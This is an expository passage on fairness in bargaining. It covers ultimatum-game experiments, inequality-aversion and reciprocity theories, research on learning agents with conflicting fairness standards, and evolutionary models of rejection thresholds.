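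Stastny and colleagues state the condition more broadly, requiring that no player should lose when any payoff rises, and they list the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as meeting it. The $50 limit is a counterexample, because lifting it only adds possible outcomes, yet the proposer's share under that solution falls from $73.21 to $61.80.

The two solutions also differ on how to divide the two copies of the book. The Nash solution gives each sibling one copy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery that gives the sister both copies one time in three and otherwise gives each sibling one, so each expects two-thirds of the most they could have had. This partly addresses her complaint.

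None of the four rules describes how the players would reach agreement. If the players alternate offers and lose very little from delay, equilibrium play comes close to the Nash solution. In the ultimatum game, the rules can matter only by influencing which offers the responder is prepared to reject, and she may not use the same rule as the proposer.

### Chips worth more to one side

An experimenter can make the same object worth different amounts of money to two people. Suppose the players divide 100 chips, each worth 30 cents to the proposer and 10 cents to the responder. An even split of the chips gives the proposer $15 and the responder $5. For both to get the same amount of money, the proposer must keep 25 chips and give away 75, which leaves each player with $7.50. This also lowers their combined payoff from $20 to $15.

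In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had people play the ultimatum game with chips that were worth different amounts of money to the proposer and the responder. They also varied whether only the proposer, only the responder, or both knew the exchange rates.

Offers generally reflected a self-serving definition of fairness. Equal chips and equal money are both respectable definitions, so a proposer who wants to feel fair can choose the one that earns him more. With the rates above, that is an equal split of the chips. If the rates were reversed, it would be an equal split of the money, because he would then keep 75 chips.

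Responders also cared about relative income, which affected both offers and rejections. They were significantly more likely to reject an unequal division of money that the proposer had intended than a comparable one that was clearly unintentional. For example, a proposer who doesn't know what a chip is worth to the other player can offer 50 chips without intending an unequal division of money.

Rejections were unusually frequent when both players knew the rates and the proposer's chips were worth more. Kagel and colleagues attribute this to conflicting norms of fairness. The proposer can defend an even split of the chips, but the responder can see that it gives the proposer much more money. This explanation is plausible, but the responder also knows that the proposer was aware of the inequality, so dislike of intended inequality probably accounts for some of the rejections.

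Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023) used this design in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*. They had 374 people trade as buyers and sellers for 30 rounds. The good was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer, with equal probability, and cost the seller 10 or 30, also with equal probability. The buyer proposed a price, and the seller accepted or rejected it. Each player knew their own value or cost, and the experimenters varied whether they also knew the other player's.

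At a price of 40, a seller with a cost of 10 gains 30. If the buyer's value is 70, he also gains 30, and the deal looks fair. If his value is 90, he gains 50. When sellers couldn't see the buyer's value, buyers with high values made lower offers, much as if their values were low, and sellers accepted these offers. When buyers couldn't see the seller's cost, sellers with high costs were more willing to accept a poor share, perhaps because the buyer couldn't have known that it was poor.

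Huang and colleagues measured inequality as the buyer's gain minus the seller's, as a percentage of the total gain from trade. They counted it as zero if the seller gained more or rejected the offer. In the last ten rounds, inequality averaged 10.2% when both players had full information, about 20% when one lacked information and 25% when both lacked it. With less information, sellers got a smaller share of the gain but accepted offers about as often. Most negotiations outside the laboratory are more like these games with missing information than like the basic game, so the basic game may exaggerate how much fairness affects prices.

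### When fairness standards conflict

People disagree about what is fair even when nobody is hiding anything. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which some people imagined they had worked seven hours for a certain payment and others imagined they had worked ten hours on the same task. Most people thought the ten-hour workers should get either the same hourly wage as the seven-hour workers or the same total pay.

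Her model shows when this kind of disagreement prevents a deal. Suppose the players divide 100, and if the responder rejects the offer, she gets 40 and the proposer gets nothing. The proposer thinks 50–50 is fair. The responder thinks she should get her outside option of 40 plus half of the remaining 60, for a total of 70. Each player loses utility when the outcome differs from what they consider fair.

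Suppose the responder loses one unit of utility for each unit by which the payoff gap is worse for her than the gap she considers fair, and half a unit for each unit by which it is better. At an offer of 60 she is 20 ahead of the proposer, but she thinks she should be 40 ahead, so her utility is 60 − 20 = 40. Refusing also gives her a utility of 40, so her threshold is 60.

A proposer who understands the responder's standard offers her 60 because he would rather do that than get nothing, even though he thinks it is too much. Kohnz proves that this holds generally in the model if the players' outside options add up to less than the total. Conflicting standards alone therefore don't cause rejections if the proposer knows the responder's standard and how strongly she feels about it.

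Suppose the proposer assumes that the responder also regards 50–50 as fair. He reasons that refusing would make her uncomfortable because it would leave her 40 ahead of him. If she loses half a unit of utility for each unit of that gap, refusing is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to her. An offer of 40 would leave her 20 behind him and also be worth 40 − 20 = 20, so he concludes that 40 is her threshold. If he doesn't much mind being ahead himself, he offers 40, and she rejects it. He would have been willing to offer what she wanted, but he misjudged what she would find fair.

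Some evidence fits this account. In an experiment by Knez and Camerer that Kohnz cites, players had $10 to split, and the proposer's outside option was $3 while the responder's was either $2 or $4. Responders rejected between 45% and 48% of offers, compared with around 20% in ordinary two-player games. Buchan, Croson and Johnson found more rejections in the United States when the proposer had an outside option than when neither player did, but no significant difference in Japan.

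Another experiment, by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, gave responders an outside option of 10 and let proposers choose between giving them 12 out of 20 and giving them 15. Of the responders, 24% rejected 12 and 4% rejected 15. The experimenters took these rejections as a sign of spite, since even 12 was more than the proposer kept. But a responder who starts from her outside option and expects half of the remaining 10 would regard 15 as fair. The results fit both explanations, because both predict more rejections at 12 than at 15. None of these experiments directly measured what proposers believed about the other side's standard, although the model's predictions depend mostly on those beliefs.

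### Learning agents with different standards

Stastny and colleagues raised the same problem for AI systems in 2021. Two companies might separately train programs to negotiate for them, each with a reasonable idea of fairness, and find that the programs can't agree. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning disagreement over how to choose among agreements that benefit both sides.

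Their simplest test is a game in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the payoffs are (4, 1). If both choose Stravinsky, they are (2, 2), and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the greater total utility, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. A coin toss that both players can see gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). This is the Nash solution because it has the largest product of the two players' payoffs, 4.5. There is a principle behind each choice, but players who follow different principles may end up at different concerts and get nothing.

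The researchers trained agents in repeated versions of four small games. Two of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, have a single obvious way to cooperate, while the concert game and a game about collecting coins have several. Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat. They learned a way of cooperating that maximized a chosen measure of joint welfare and switched to punishment when they detected that the other agent had stopped cooperating. Others had no stated welfare measure but considered how their moves would affect what the other agent learned.

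Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the two games with one obvious way to cooperate. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together, even when both agents pursued the same kind of welfare. They did much worse when one maximized total utility and the other gave weight to equality.

The coin game shows one way this happens. The two agents' total payoff is largest if they always collect a shared coin together, but one of them gains more from it. An agent that values equality expects the worse-off agent to sometimes take a coin of its own. The tit-for-tat agent counted some of these moves as defection and punished them. A responder makes a similar mistake if she rejects an offer as greedy when the proposer thought it was fair.

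As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable fairness standards instead of a single one. If an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again at random from its own set, and it punishes only behavior that fits no standard. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts either total utility or equality, and its partner accepts only equality, the pair always ends up with equality. A designer who expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing. (A rule that rejects offers below one's own standard only some of the time is one possible compromise.)

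The agents in these tests also knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real negotiators rarely do. If they had to ask each other, both would have a reason to lie. When the $100 is divided by the equal-utility solution, a responder whose utility is really 10√*y* would receive $38.20 if she told the truth and $90.49 if she claimed that her utility was only a tenth of that. Under the greatest-total solution, she would instead benefit from exaggerating her utility.

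## Why people reject unequal offers

Someone who turns down $2 out of $10 may dislike getting so much less than the proposer, or may want to punish the proposer for offering so little. Economists have built theories on both motives. Either motive explains most rejections in the basic game, so experimenters have had to change the rules to find out which matters more. The motives behind offers are also unclear, because a proposer who offers half may be generous or may only fear rejection.

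### What people offer and what they refuse

In the first experiment, by Guth and colleagues, 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, the most common offer. Falk reports that when the players came back a week later, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. The proposers had apparently learned to ask for more, but the responders had not become more willing to accept less.

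*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, leaving out games for imaginary money and most variants of the rules. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the total and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The rejection rate is low partly because most proposers don't make very low offers. For offers of the same size, the rate was about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state their lowest acceptable offer before seeing the real one, perhaps because it is easier to be strict about an offer that might never come.

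Responders care much more about their share of the total than about the amount of money they get. Oosterbeek and colleagues calculate that raising an offer by one percentage point reduces rejections as much as making the total 48% larger. The average total in their data was about $37, so one percentage point was worth about 37 cents to the responder. If the total grew by 48% and the proposer still offered 40% of it, the responder would get about $7 more.

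Very large sums may still make people more willing to accept low offers. In an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues published in 2011, villagers in northeast India divided sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 40 weeks' wages. The rejection rate approached zero as the sum grew, whereas people in Slovakia had still refused many low offers when more than a week's wage was at stake. Andersen's team told proposers in the instructions that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer. This encouraged low offers, which are otherwise too rare to study at high stakes, but it also presented the game as purely about money.

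Average offers vary considerably between places. Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon, dividing the equivalent of $160, offered 26% on average, and all but one of 21 responders accepted. A small group in Japan, dividing $50, offered 51%. It's hard to tell whether culture explains these gaps. Oosterbeek and colleagues note that researchers usually compare one city in each country, so the difference between Pittsburgh and Jerusalem may be no larger than the difference between Pittsburgh and New York. Two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether Americans or Japanese people offer more. In the pooled data, offers didn't differ significantly between regions of the world, but responders in Asia rejected more than those in the United States, and responders in the eastern United States rejected more than those in the west.

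Henrich (2004) reports on a project that ran the game in small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. The results varied with how people dealt with one another in everyday life. In the first 15 societies, for example, people who relied more on buying and selling made higher offers. Some groups in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a chapter of an economics textbook, suggests that these responders disliked inequality even in their own favour, or didn't want the social debt that comes with a large gift.

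### What a selfish proposer should offer

If responders refuse low offers often enough, a proposer who cares only about money should offer a lot. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015) reports acceptance rates that can be used to check this. The researchers told 306 students at a Californian university that 20 earlier participants had each proposed a way to divide $10. Each student responded to four offers each of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and a few students, chosen at random, were paid according to their answers. The students accepted 96% of the $5 offers, 79% of the $4 offers, 45% of the $3 offers, 27% of the $2 offers and 20% of the $1 offers.

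A proposer who offers $5 to a student from this group has a 0.96 probability of keeping the other $5, so his expected earnings are 0.96 × $5 = $4.80. If he offers $4, they are 0.79 × $6 = $4.74. Offers of $3, $2 and $1 give him $3.15, $2.16 and $1.80. He therefore does best by offering half, even if he has no wish to be fair, though offering $4 earns him only 6 cents less on average.

The table repeats the calculation for three other groups, with acceptance rates in brackets. The figures for Leuven in Belgium come from *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011), in which 403 psychology students responded to ten offers from a total of €10, none of them €4. The last two columns use CORE Econ's figures from a 2006 paper by Henrich and colleagues.

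| Offer out of 10 | Students in California | Students in Leuven | Farmers in Kenya | Students in the 2006 US sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.80 (96%) | 4.90 (98%) | 5.00 (100%) | 5.00 (100%) |
| 4 | 4.74 (79%) | – | 5.76 (96%) | 5.40 (90%) |
| 3 | 3.15 (45%) | 3.15 (45%) | 3.64 (52%) | 5.95 (85%) |
| 2 | 2.16 (27%) | 1.36 (17%) | 0.80 (10%) | 5.20 (65%) |
| 1 | 1.80 (20%) | 0.99 (11%) | 0.00 (0%) | 5.40 (60%) |

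The best offer for a selfish proposer is half in California, 40% among the Kenyan farmers and 30% among the American students in the last column. The best offer was also the most common one in both 2006 groups. About half of the farmers offered 40%, and about a third of the students offered 30%. (CORE Econ elsewhere gives the farmers' acceptance rate for 40% as 89%, but 40% is still the best offer at that rate.) People in rural Missouri rejected low offers even more often than the farmers did, so these results don't show that Kenyans care more about fairness than Americans.

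Nobody in either 2006 group accepted an offer of zero, although a selfish responder would have no reason to prefer either answer.

Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers measure them. In an earlier study, Calvillo and Burgeno showed 184 students from the same university a single offer of $2 out of $10, and 54.3% accepted it, twice the rate in the study with 20 offers. An offer of $2 may look worse next to several offers of $5. Almost half of the students still refused, which is about the usual rate for offers of 20% or less in industrialized societies, according to *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers*. A proposer facing students who saw only one offer could expect $4.34 from offering $2, which is still less than $4.80, but the penalty for a low offer is much smaller than in the table.

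### Generosity or fear of rejection

A proposer who makes the most profitable offer may have motives other than money. Proposers and responders come from the same population, so if responders dislike unequal shares, many proposers probably do too. The dictator game helps separate these motives by taking away the responder's power to refuse. One player divides the money and the other receives whatever the first one gives, so a selfish player would give nothing.

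Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994. People gave significantly less as dictators than they offered as proposers, though many dictators gave something. The researchers concluded that a taste for fairness can't fully explain offers in the ultimatum game. Christoph Engel later pooled more than 20,000 decisions from dictator games and found that people gave away about 28% of the total on average and over a third gave nothing. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer 40% on average, and the difference suggests that fear of rejection accounts for a bit less than a third of the average offer.

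That comparison probably makes people look more generous than they are. In an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, more dictators kept everything when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. John List found that dictators gave less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. Dictators therefore give some of the money because they are being watched, or because the rules let them give but not take.

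In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick used the game in 1995 to test whether proposers fear punishment or only the experimenter's disapproval. In their ultimatum game, 30% of outcomes matched the prediction for selfish players. When the experimenter couldn't identify the players, the figure rose to 46%. In the impunity game, it was nearly 100%.

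This makes proposers look even less generous than dictators, which is odd, since neither has anything to fear from the other player. Part of the reason may be that an impunity game usually offers the proposer only two divisions, one equal and one very unequal, so he can't ease his conscience with a small gift. He may also feel less responsible for someone who can say no. The threat of losing money if the other player refuses clearly raises offers, but how much people would give without that threat depends heavily on the details of the experiment.

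### A dislike of unequal shares

None of this explains why responders refuse. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are the ones who are behind. If player *i* receives *x*ᵢ and the other player receives *x*ⱼ, player *i*'s utility is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α·max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β·max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

The number α measures how much she minds being behind, and β measures how much she minds being ahead. Only one penalty applies at a time, because she can't be both behind and ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. If β were above 1, she would throw away her own money to reduce her lead.

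Let the total be 1 and suppose that the proposer offers a share *s* of less than half. He keeps 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting gives her a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), and rejecting gives her 0, because both get nothing and there is no inequality. She accepts if

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which is the same as *s*(1 + 2α) ≥ α.

Her rejection threshold is therefore α/(1 + 2α) of the total. It is zero if α is 0, a quarter if α is ½, a third if α is 1, and four-ninths if α is 4. The threshold stays below a half however large α is, so she never refuses an equal split. If β is below 1, she never refuses more than half either, so the responders in Papua New Guinea who refused such offers must have had a larger β or some other motive.

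Fehr and Schmidt estimated from earlier experiments that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% an α of ½, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. If so, everyone should accept $5 out of $10, 90% should accept $4, 60% should accept $3, and 30% should accept $2 or $1. The Californian students' acceptance rates for the same offers, from $5 down to $1, were 96%, 79%, 45%, 27% and 20%. These are somewhat lower than predicted, but they follow the general pattern of the estimate, which was made 16 years earlier.

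In the sharing game, if the sister accepts 2–0, she gets nothing and is two presents behind, so her utility is −2α. Refusing gives her 0, so she strictly prefers to refuse whenever α is above zero, just as she did when her grandmother gave her a sweet for disagreeing. She accepts 1–1, which gives her one present and no inequality. She also accepts 0–2 if β is below 1, because her utility, 2 − 2β, is then positive. Her plan is then "no, yes, yes", her brother's best proposal is 1–1, and this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If she minds being ahead so much that β is above 1, she refuses 0–2, but he still proposes 1–1.

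The sister loses nothing by refusing, so even a very slight dislike of inequality is enough to make her refuse. A responder in the $10 game will refuse $1.99 only if her dislike of inequality, α, is above about ⅓.

The formula can also explain why responders accept lower offers when they compete. CORE Econ describes an experiment in which a proposer made one offer to two responders. If either accepted, that responder and the proposer shared the money, and the other responder got nothing. The average accepted offer was 26%, compared with 43% when there was one responder. With two responders, one who refuses may still end up with less than the proposer, because the other may accept. For the same reason, refusing doesn't guarantee that the proposer goes unpaid, so someone who wanted revenge would also have less reason to refuse.

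The formula predicts what dictators do less well. Giving away a dollar costs a dictator one dollar and closes the gap by two, so he gains 2β − 1 as long as he is ahead. The formula therefore predicts that he will give exactly half if β is above ½ and nothing if it is below, but many real dictators give something in between. A penalty that grows faster as the gap widens would allow for this, but it would make the threshold more complicated.

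Equal money may also be the wrong standard when one player has a better claim to it. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which people bid in an auction for the two roles. The winning bids for the proposer's role were about twice those for the responder's, and proposers hardly ever offered half. They offered close to a third, which gave each player a share in proportion to what they had paid for their role. In other experiments, proposers who had won their role by doing better in a quiz also offered less. Güth and Kocher suggest that people share equally because neither player has earned the money. If so, a theory of fairness needs to account for what each player deserves, and α and β don't do that.

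### A fixed share or a price for fairness

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival theory of inequality aversion in 2000. In their model, a player cares about her own money and about her share of everything the players receive. She likes an average share best, which is a half when there are two players. If both get nothing, the model treats their shares as equal. A simple version for a responder who receives *y* out of a total of *c* is

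*U* = *y* − *b*(½ − *y*/*c*)²,

where *b* measures how much she cares about her share. Rejecting gives her 0, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

The two theories make different predictions about large sums. Suppose *b* is 75 in Bolton and Ockenfels's formula. An offer of $3 out of $10 falls short of an equal share by 0.2, and 75 × 0.2² = 3, so the responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting it, and her threshold is 30%. If the total is $100, her threshold is only about $11, or 11%. At $1,000 it is less than 2%, because her dislike of a poor share has a limit and enough money outweighs it. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the gap grows in proportion to the total, so the threshold is the same fraction of any sum. The results from India fit Bolton and Ockenfels better. Most laboratory experiments use totals too similar to show much difference between the theories.

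The two theories also differ when there is a third player. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a player compares her share with that of each other player, while in Bolton and Ockenfels's she compares it only with the average. Werner Güth and Eric van Damme had proposers divide money between themselves, a responder and a third person who had no say. A low share for the third person hardly ever led responders to reject an offer. Responders seem to have cared more about how they were treated themselves than about inequality in general.

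### The same offer with different alternatives

In both theories of inequality aversion, a responder's answer depends only on who gets what. If accepting gives the proposer $8 and her $2, and rejecting leaves both with nothing, she should give the same answer however the offer came about. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). In three games, the proposer chose between two ways to divide ten points. One was always 8/2, with eight points for himself and two for the responder. The other was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0, depending on the game. In a fourth game, he could propose only 8/2. Each responder stated her answers for all four games.

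Responders rejected an 8/2 split, which gave the proposer 8 and them 2, about 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5/5. The rejection rate was 27% when the alternative was 2/8, 18% when there was no alternative, and 9% when the alternative was 10/0. The payoffs from accepting and rejecting 8/2 were the same in every game, so a theory based only on those payoffs can't explain why the rate fell from 44% to 9%.

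A theory of reciprocity can explain most of it. Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. He measured kindness by comparing what one player gives another with what he could have given. Suppose that the proposer expects the responder to accept either of two divisions. The kindness of his offer is then

(her points − the midpoint of the two offers) / (the higher offer − the lower offer).

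When the alternative is 5/5, the midpoint is 3.5, and an 8/2 offer has a kindness of (2 − 3.5)/3 = −½. When the alternative is 10/0, the midpoint is 1, and the same offer has a kindness of (2 − 1)/2 = +½.

| Proposer's alternative to 8/2 | Kindness of 8/2 | Responders rejecting 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −½ | 44% |
| 2/8 | −½ | 27% |
| none | 0 | 18% |
| 10/0 | +½ | 9% |

The formula gets the order right, except that it gives the first two games the same value. It counts only what the responder could have had. Responders apparently also considered how much the proposer would have had to give up, and they blamed him less for not giving away eight points than for not giving away five.

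In Rabin's model, the responder's utility is her own money plus the proposer's kindness multiplied by one plus her own kindness. Her own kindness is 0 if she accepts and −1, the lowest possible value, if she rejects. If each point is worth *v* to her and the proposer's kindness is −½, accepting an offer of two points gives her 2*v* − ½ and rejecting it gives her 0. She rejects only if *v* is below ¼. Kindness can't grow with the stakes, so she should care less about it when more money is involved, as in Bolton and Ockenfels's theory. However, the model is an imperfect fit for the ultimatum game because it covers only games in which players choose without seeing each other's moves, and it requires their beliefs about each other to be correct. Later theorists extended the idea to games with a first and a second mover.

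Sally Blount had already tested the role of intentions in 1995 by asking people for the smallest part of $10 they would accept and varying who or what chose the division. The average answer was $2.91 when the division was chosen by another participant, who would keep the rest, $2.08 when it was chosen by a third person with nothing to gain, and $1.20 when it was chosen by a random device.

Inequality aversion should produce the same threshold in all these cases, because the other participant always receives the rest. Rearranging Fehr and Schmidt's formula for the threshold gives α = *s*/(1 − 2*s*), where *s* is the smallest acceptable share. A threshold of $2.91 then implies an α of about 0.70, and a threshold of $1.20 implies about 0.16. If α measured only a dislike of having less than the other participant, it wouldn't fall by more than three-quarters when a machine made the choice.

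Inequality aversion can explain why people still wanted more than a dollar from a random device, which can't be unkind, and why 18% of responders rejected an 8/2 split when the proposer had no choice. Pure reciprocity doesn't explain these refusals, so people seem to dislike both the inequality and the intention behind it. Falk and Fischbacher later built a theory that includes both.

Another reply is that people may care whether a procedure is fair as well as what its result is. A lottery that gives both players the same chance treats them equally before the draw, even if one of them ends up with most of the money. Bolton, Ockenfels and Jordi Brandts found in 2005 that people resisted an unequal result less when it came from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. With this change, the theory is still based on equality, but it no longer holds that only the final payoffs matter.

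The design of the four-game experiment may also have exaggerated the effect. Each responder answered the same offer four times with different alternatives beside it, which encourages comparison. The Californian students' answers to $2 changed by almost as much depending on whether they saw one offer or twenty. But Blount's results also suggest that intentions matter, and Kagel, Kim and Moser had earlier found that people reject intended inequality more often than unintended inequality. The role of intentions is therefore probably not just a result of how the question was asked.

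One could also read α as a rough summary of several motives, including a wish to punish. This reading works in the basic game, where the proposer can nearly always choose an equal split and a low offer is nearly always deliberate. It fails when the proposer's alternatives change, because each set of alternatives needs its own value of α. Anyone predicting rejections in an unfamiliar negotiation should therefore ask what else the proposer could have offered.

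### Anger and self-control

Some psychologists think people refuse because an unfair offer makes them angry and they fail to control the impulse to retaliate. On this view, accepting $2 takes self-control. Calvillo and Burgeno list several findings that support this view. People reject more unfair offers under time pressure, after too little sleep or after drinking alcohol, and they accept more after a ten-minute wait.

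Researchers in both the $10 and €10 student studies also gave the students a cognitive reflection test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Students who did better on the test accepted more offers. The correlation between test score and acceptance was 0.27 for unfair offers in Leuven and 0.14 for all offers in California.

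These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the differences between people, and 0.27 for about 7%. In California, the link was no stronger for $1 offers than for $5 offers. If it came from resisting an angry impulse, it should be stronger for $1 offers, which give people more reason to be angry. De Neys and colleagues also invited back the nine students who had accepted the most unfair offers and the nine who had accepted the fewest. The students had to press a button when they saw one letter and hold back when they saw another. Those who had accepted more unfair offers were better at holding back, but the groups were very small.

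Some evidence also suggests that rejecting, rather than accepting, takes self-control. In 2006, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that helps people override selfish impulses. Their participants accepted more unfair offers, even though they still judged the offers unfair. Other researchers found that people who rejected offers took longer to decide. Perhaps people feel impulses both to reject and to take the money, and differ in which one they have to hold back. Even an impulsive rejection isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who thinks for a long time may still prefer to lose $2.

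The best evidence that anger matters comes from the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses. Refusing makes the shares more unequal and punishes nobody, so neither inequality aversion nor a wish to hurt an unkind proposer can explain it. Yet Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that 30% to 40% of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game. About as many refused when the proposer would never learn of it, so these responders weren't sending him a message. The researchers concluded that anger works as a form of commitment, because people who can't help refusing unfair offers are harder to exploit, even when refusing gains them nothing on a particular occasion.

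## When a habit of rejecting pays: reputation, evolution and learning

Anger can protect someone from exploitation only if proposers know, or can guess, that she would refuse a poor offer. If they do, refusing $2 today may bring her better offers later.

### Giving up $2 to get $4 later

Suppose a responder plays five games, each over $10 and each with a different proposer. Proposers offer $4 to anyone they know has refused $2, and $2 to everyone else. If she always accepts, she earns 5 × $2 = $10. If she refuses in the first game and the later proposers all hear about it, she earns nothing in that game and 4 × $4 = $16 in the others. Compared with always accepting, she makes up the lost $2 in the second game and gains $2 in each game after that.

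If only some proposers hear about her refusal, she has to go on refusing $2 from the others to keep her reputation. If three-quarters of proposers know, she averages $3 a game instead of the $2 she would get by accepting, so she recovers the $2 she lost by first refusing in two games. If half know, she averages $2 and never recovers it.

The plan also has a weakness in the last game. In the fifth game there are no later offers to improve, so a responder who cares only about money would accept $2. A proposer who knows this, and knows that it is the responder's last game, offers $2 whatever she did before. Refusing in the fourth game therefore gains her nothing, and by backward induction the same is true of every earlier game. Her reputation is safer if nobody knows which game is the last, or if she refuses out of habit instead of calculating each time.

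### Offers and thresholds that evolve

Evolutionary game theory is a way to study such habits. In its models, each player has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common, because players who use them have more offspring or because others imitate them. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, used this approach to study reputation.

In their model the total is 1, and a strategy consists of an offer *p* and a rejection threshold *q*. When player 1 meets player 2 and they play once in each role, player 1 earns

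- 1 − *p*₁ as proposer if *p*₁ ≥ *q*₂, and otherwise 0, plus
- *p*₂ as responder if *p*₂ ≥ *q*₁, and otherwise 0.

Suppose a strict player with *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.3 meets a lenient one with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1. The lenient player accepts the strict player's offer of 0.4, which leaves the strict player 0.6. When the lenient player offers 0.2, the strict player refuses, so she loses 0.2 and the lenient player loses 0.8.

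Nowak and colleagues simulated 100 players, each of whom played about 50 games in each role per generation. Players had offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherited *p* and *q* with small random mutations. When players knew nothing about each other's past, both numbers fell almost to zero. A player with a lower threshold accepts every offer a stricter player would, and sometimes others, so she never earns less. As thresholds fall, proposers can offer less without being refused, so offers fall too. Offers don't quite reach zero because mutation keeps producing a few stricter responders.

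In another version, some of the players hear about each accepted offer. A proposer then offers the smaller of his usual *p* and the lowest amount he knows the responder has accepted. Occasionally he tries a little less than his usual offer, in case the responder would take it. A responder who accepts a low offer therefore gets more low offers later. When enough players hear about each deal, *p* and *q* both rise to nearly ½, with *q* slightly lower.

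A simpler version with two possible offers, 0.4 and 0.2, shows why information matters so much. Suppose everyone offers 0.4 and refuses 0.2. A player who offers 0.4 but would accept 0.2 does just as well, because nobody offers 0.2. Such lenient players can become common by chance, and once they are common enough, offering 0.2 earns more than offering 0.4. Now suppose proposers normally offer 0.4 but sometimes find out that a responder is lenient and offer less, so that lenient players are offered 0.3 on average. Over two games, one in each role, a lenient player then earns 0.9 (0.6 as proposer and 0.3 as responder), while a strict player earns 1 (0.6 and 0.4), so leniency no longer spreads.

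Information doesn't guarantee a fair outcome even then. If more than 70% of the players offer and accept 0.2 and the rest offer and demand 0.4, the low offers still take over. But random changes are more likely to move the population from low offers to high ones than from high to low.

The model explains why thresholds rise, but they stop at ½ because of an assumption. Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies in which *p* + *q* is at most 1, so that players keep at least as much when they propose as they demand when they respond. They reason that people shouldn't regard proposing as the worse role. Without this limit, proposers who knew every threshold would end up offering nearly everything, because they would have to meet any demand.

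Another problem is that players in the model can't choose their partners. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, object that proposers might avoid a responder known for a high threshold, who would then lose the chance to play.

### Rejection without reputation

People also refuse low offers from strangers who will never learn who they are. Two well-known evolutionary models offer explanations that don't depend on reputation. Both rely on mistakes costing proposers more than responders. A responder who refuses $1 out of $10 loses $1, while a proposer who offers $1 to someone whose minimum is $2 loses the $8 they could have kept by offering $2.

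John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson published the earlier model in 1995. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, set out its equations. The total is divided into *n* units (40 in the original), and *y*ⱼ is the share of responders whose threshold is *j* units. It changes at the rate

(1 − δ)(πⱼ − π̄)*y*ⱼ + δ(1/*n* − *y*ⱼ),

where πⱼ is what those responders earn, π̄ is the average for all responders, and δ is the mutation rate. The part with πⱼ − π̄ makes a threshold more common if it earns more than average. The part with 1/*n* pulls all thresholds towards being equally common. A similar equation describes the offers.

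If almost every proposer offers 10 units, responders with thresholds of 1 and 9 earn almost the same, so the stricter ones face little pressure to change. Mutation therefore keeps a good number of them in the population. Proposers lose a lot when one rejects them, so they keep their offers high, which keeps the pressure on responders weak. Gale and colleagues also considered a version in which responders mutate more than proposers, reasoning that people with less at stake have less reason to hold on to what they have learned.

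Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, gave chance a larger role. In their simulations, 100 players all play one another, and a player's chance of being imitated is proportional to e^(*w*π), where π is her average payoff and *w* is the strength of selection. A player whose average payoff is 0.2 higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely to be imitated if *w* is 10, but only 1.002 times as likely if *w* is 0.01. Mutants receive a new offer and a new threshold, each drawn at random between 0 and 1.

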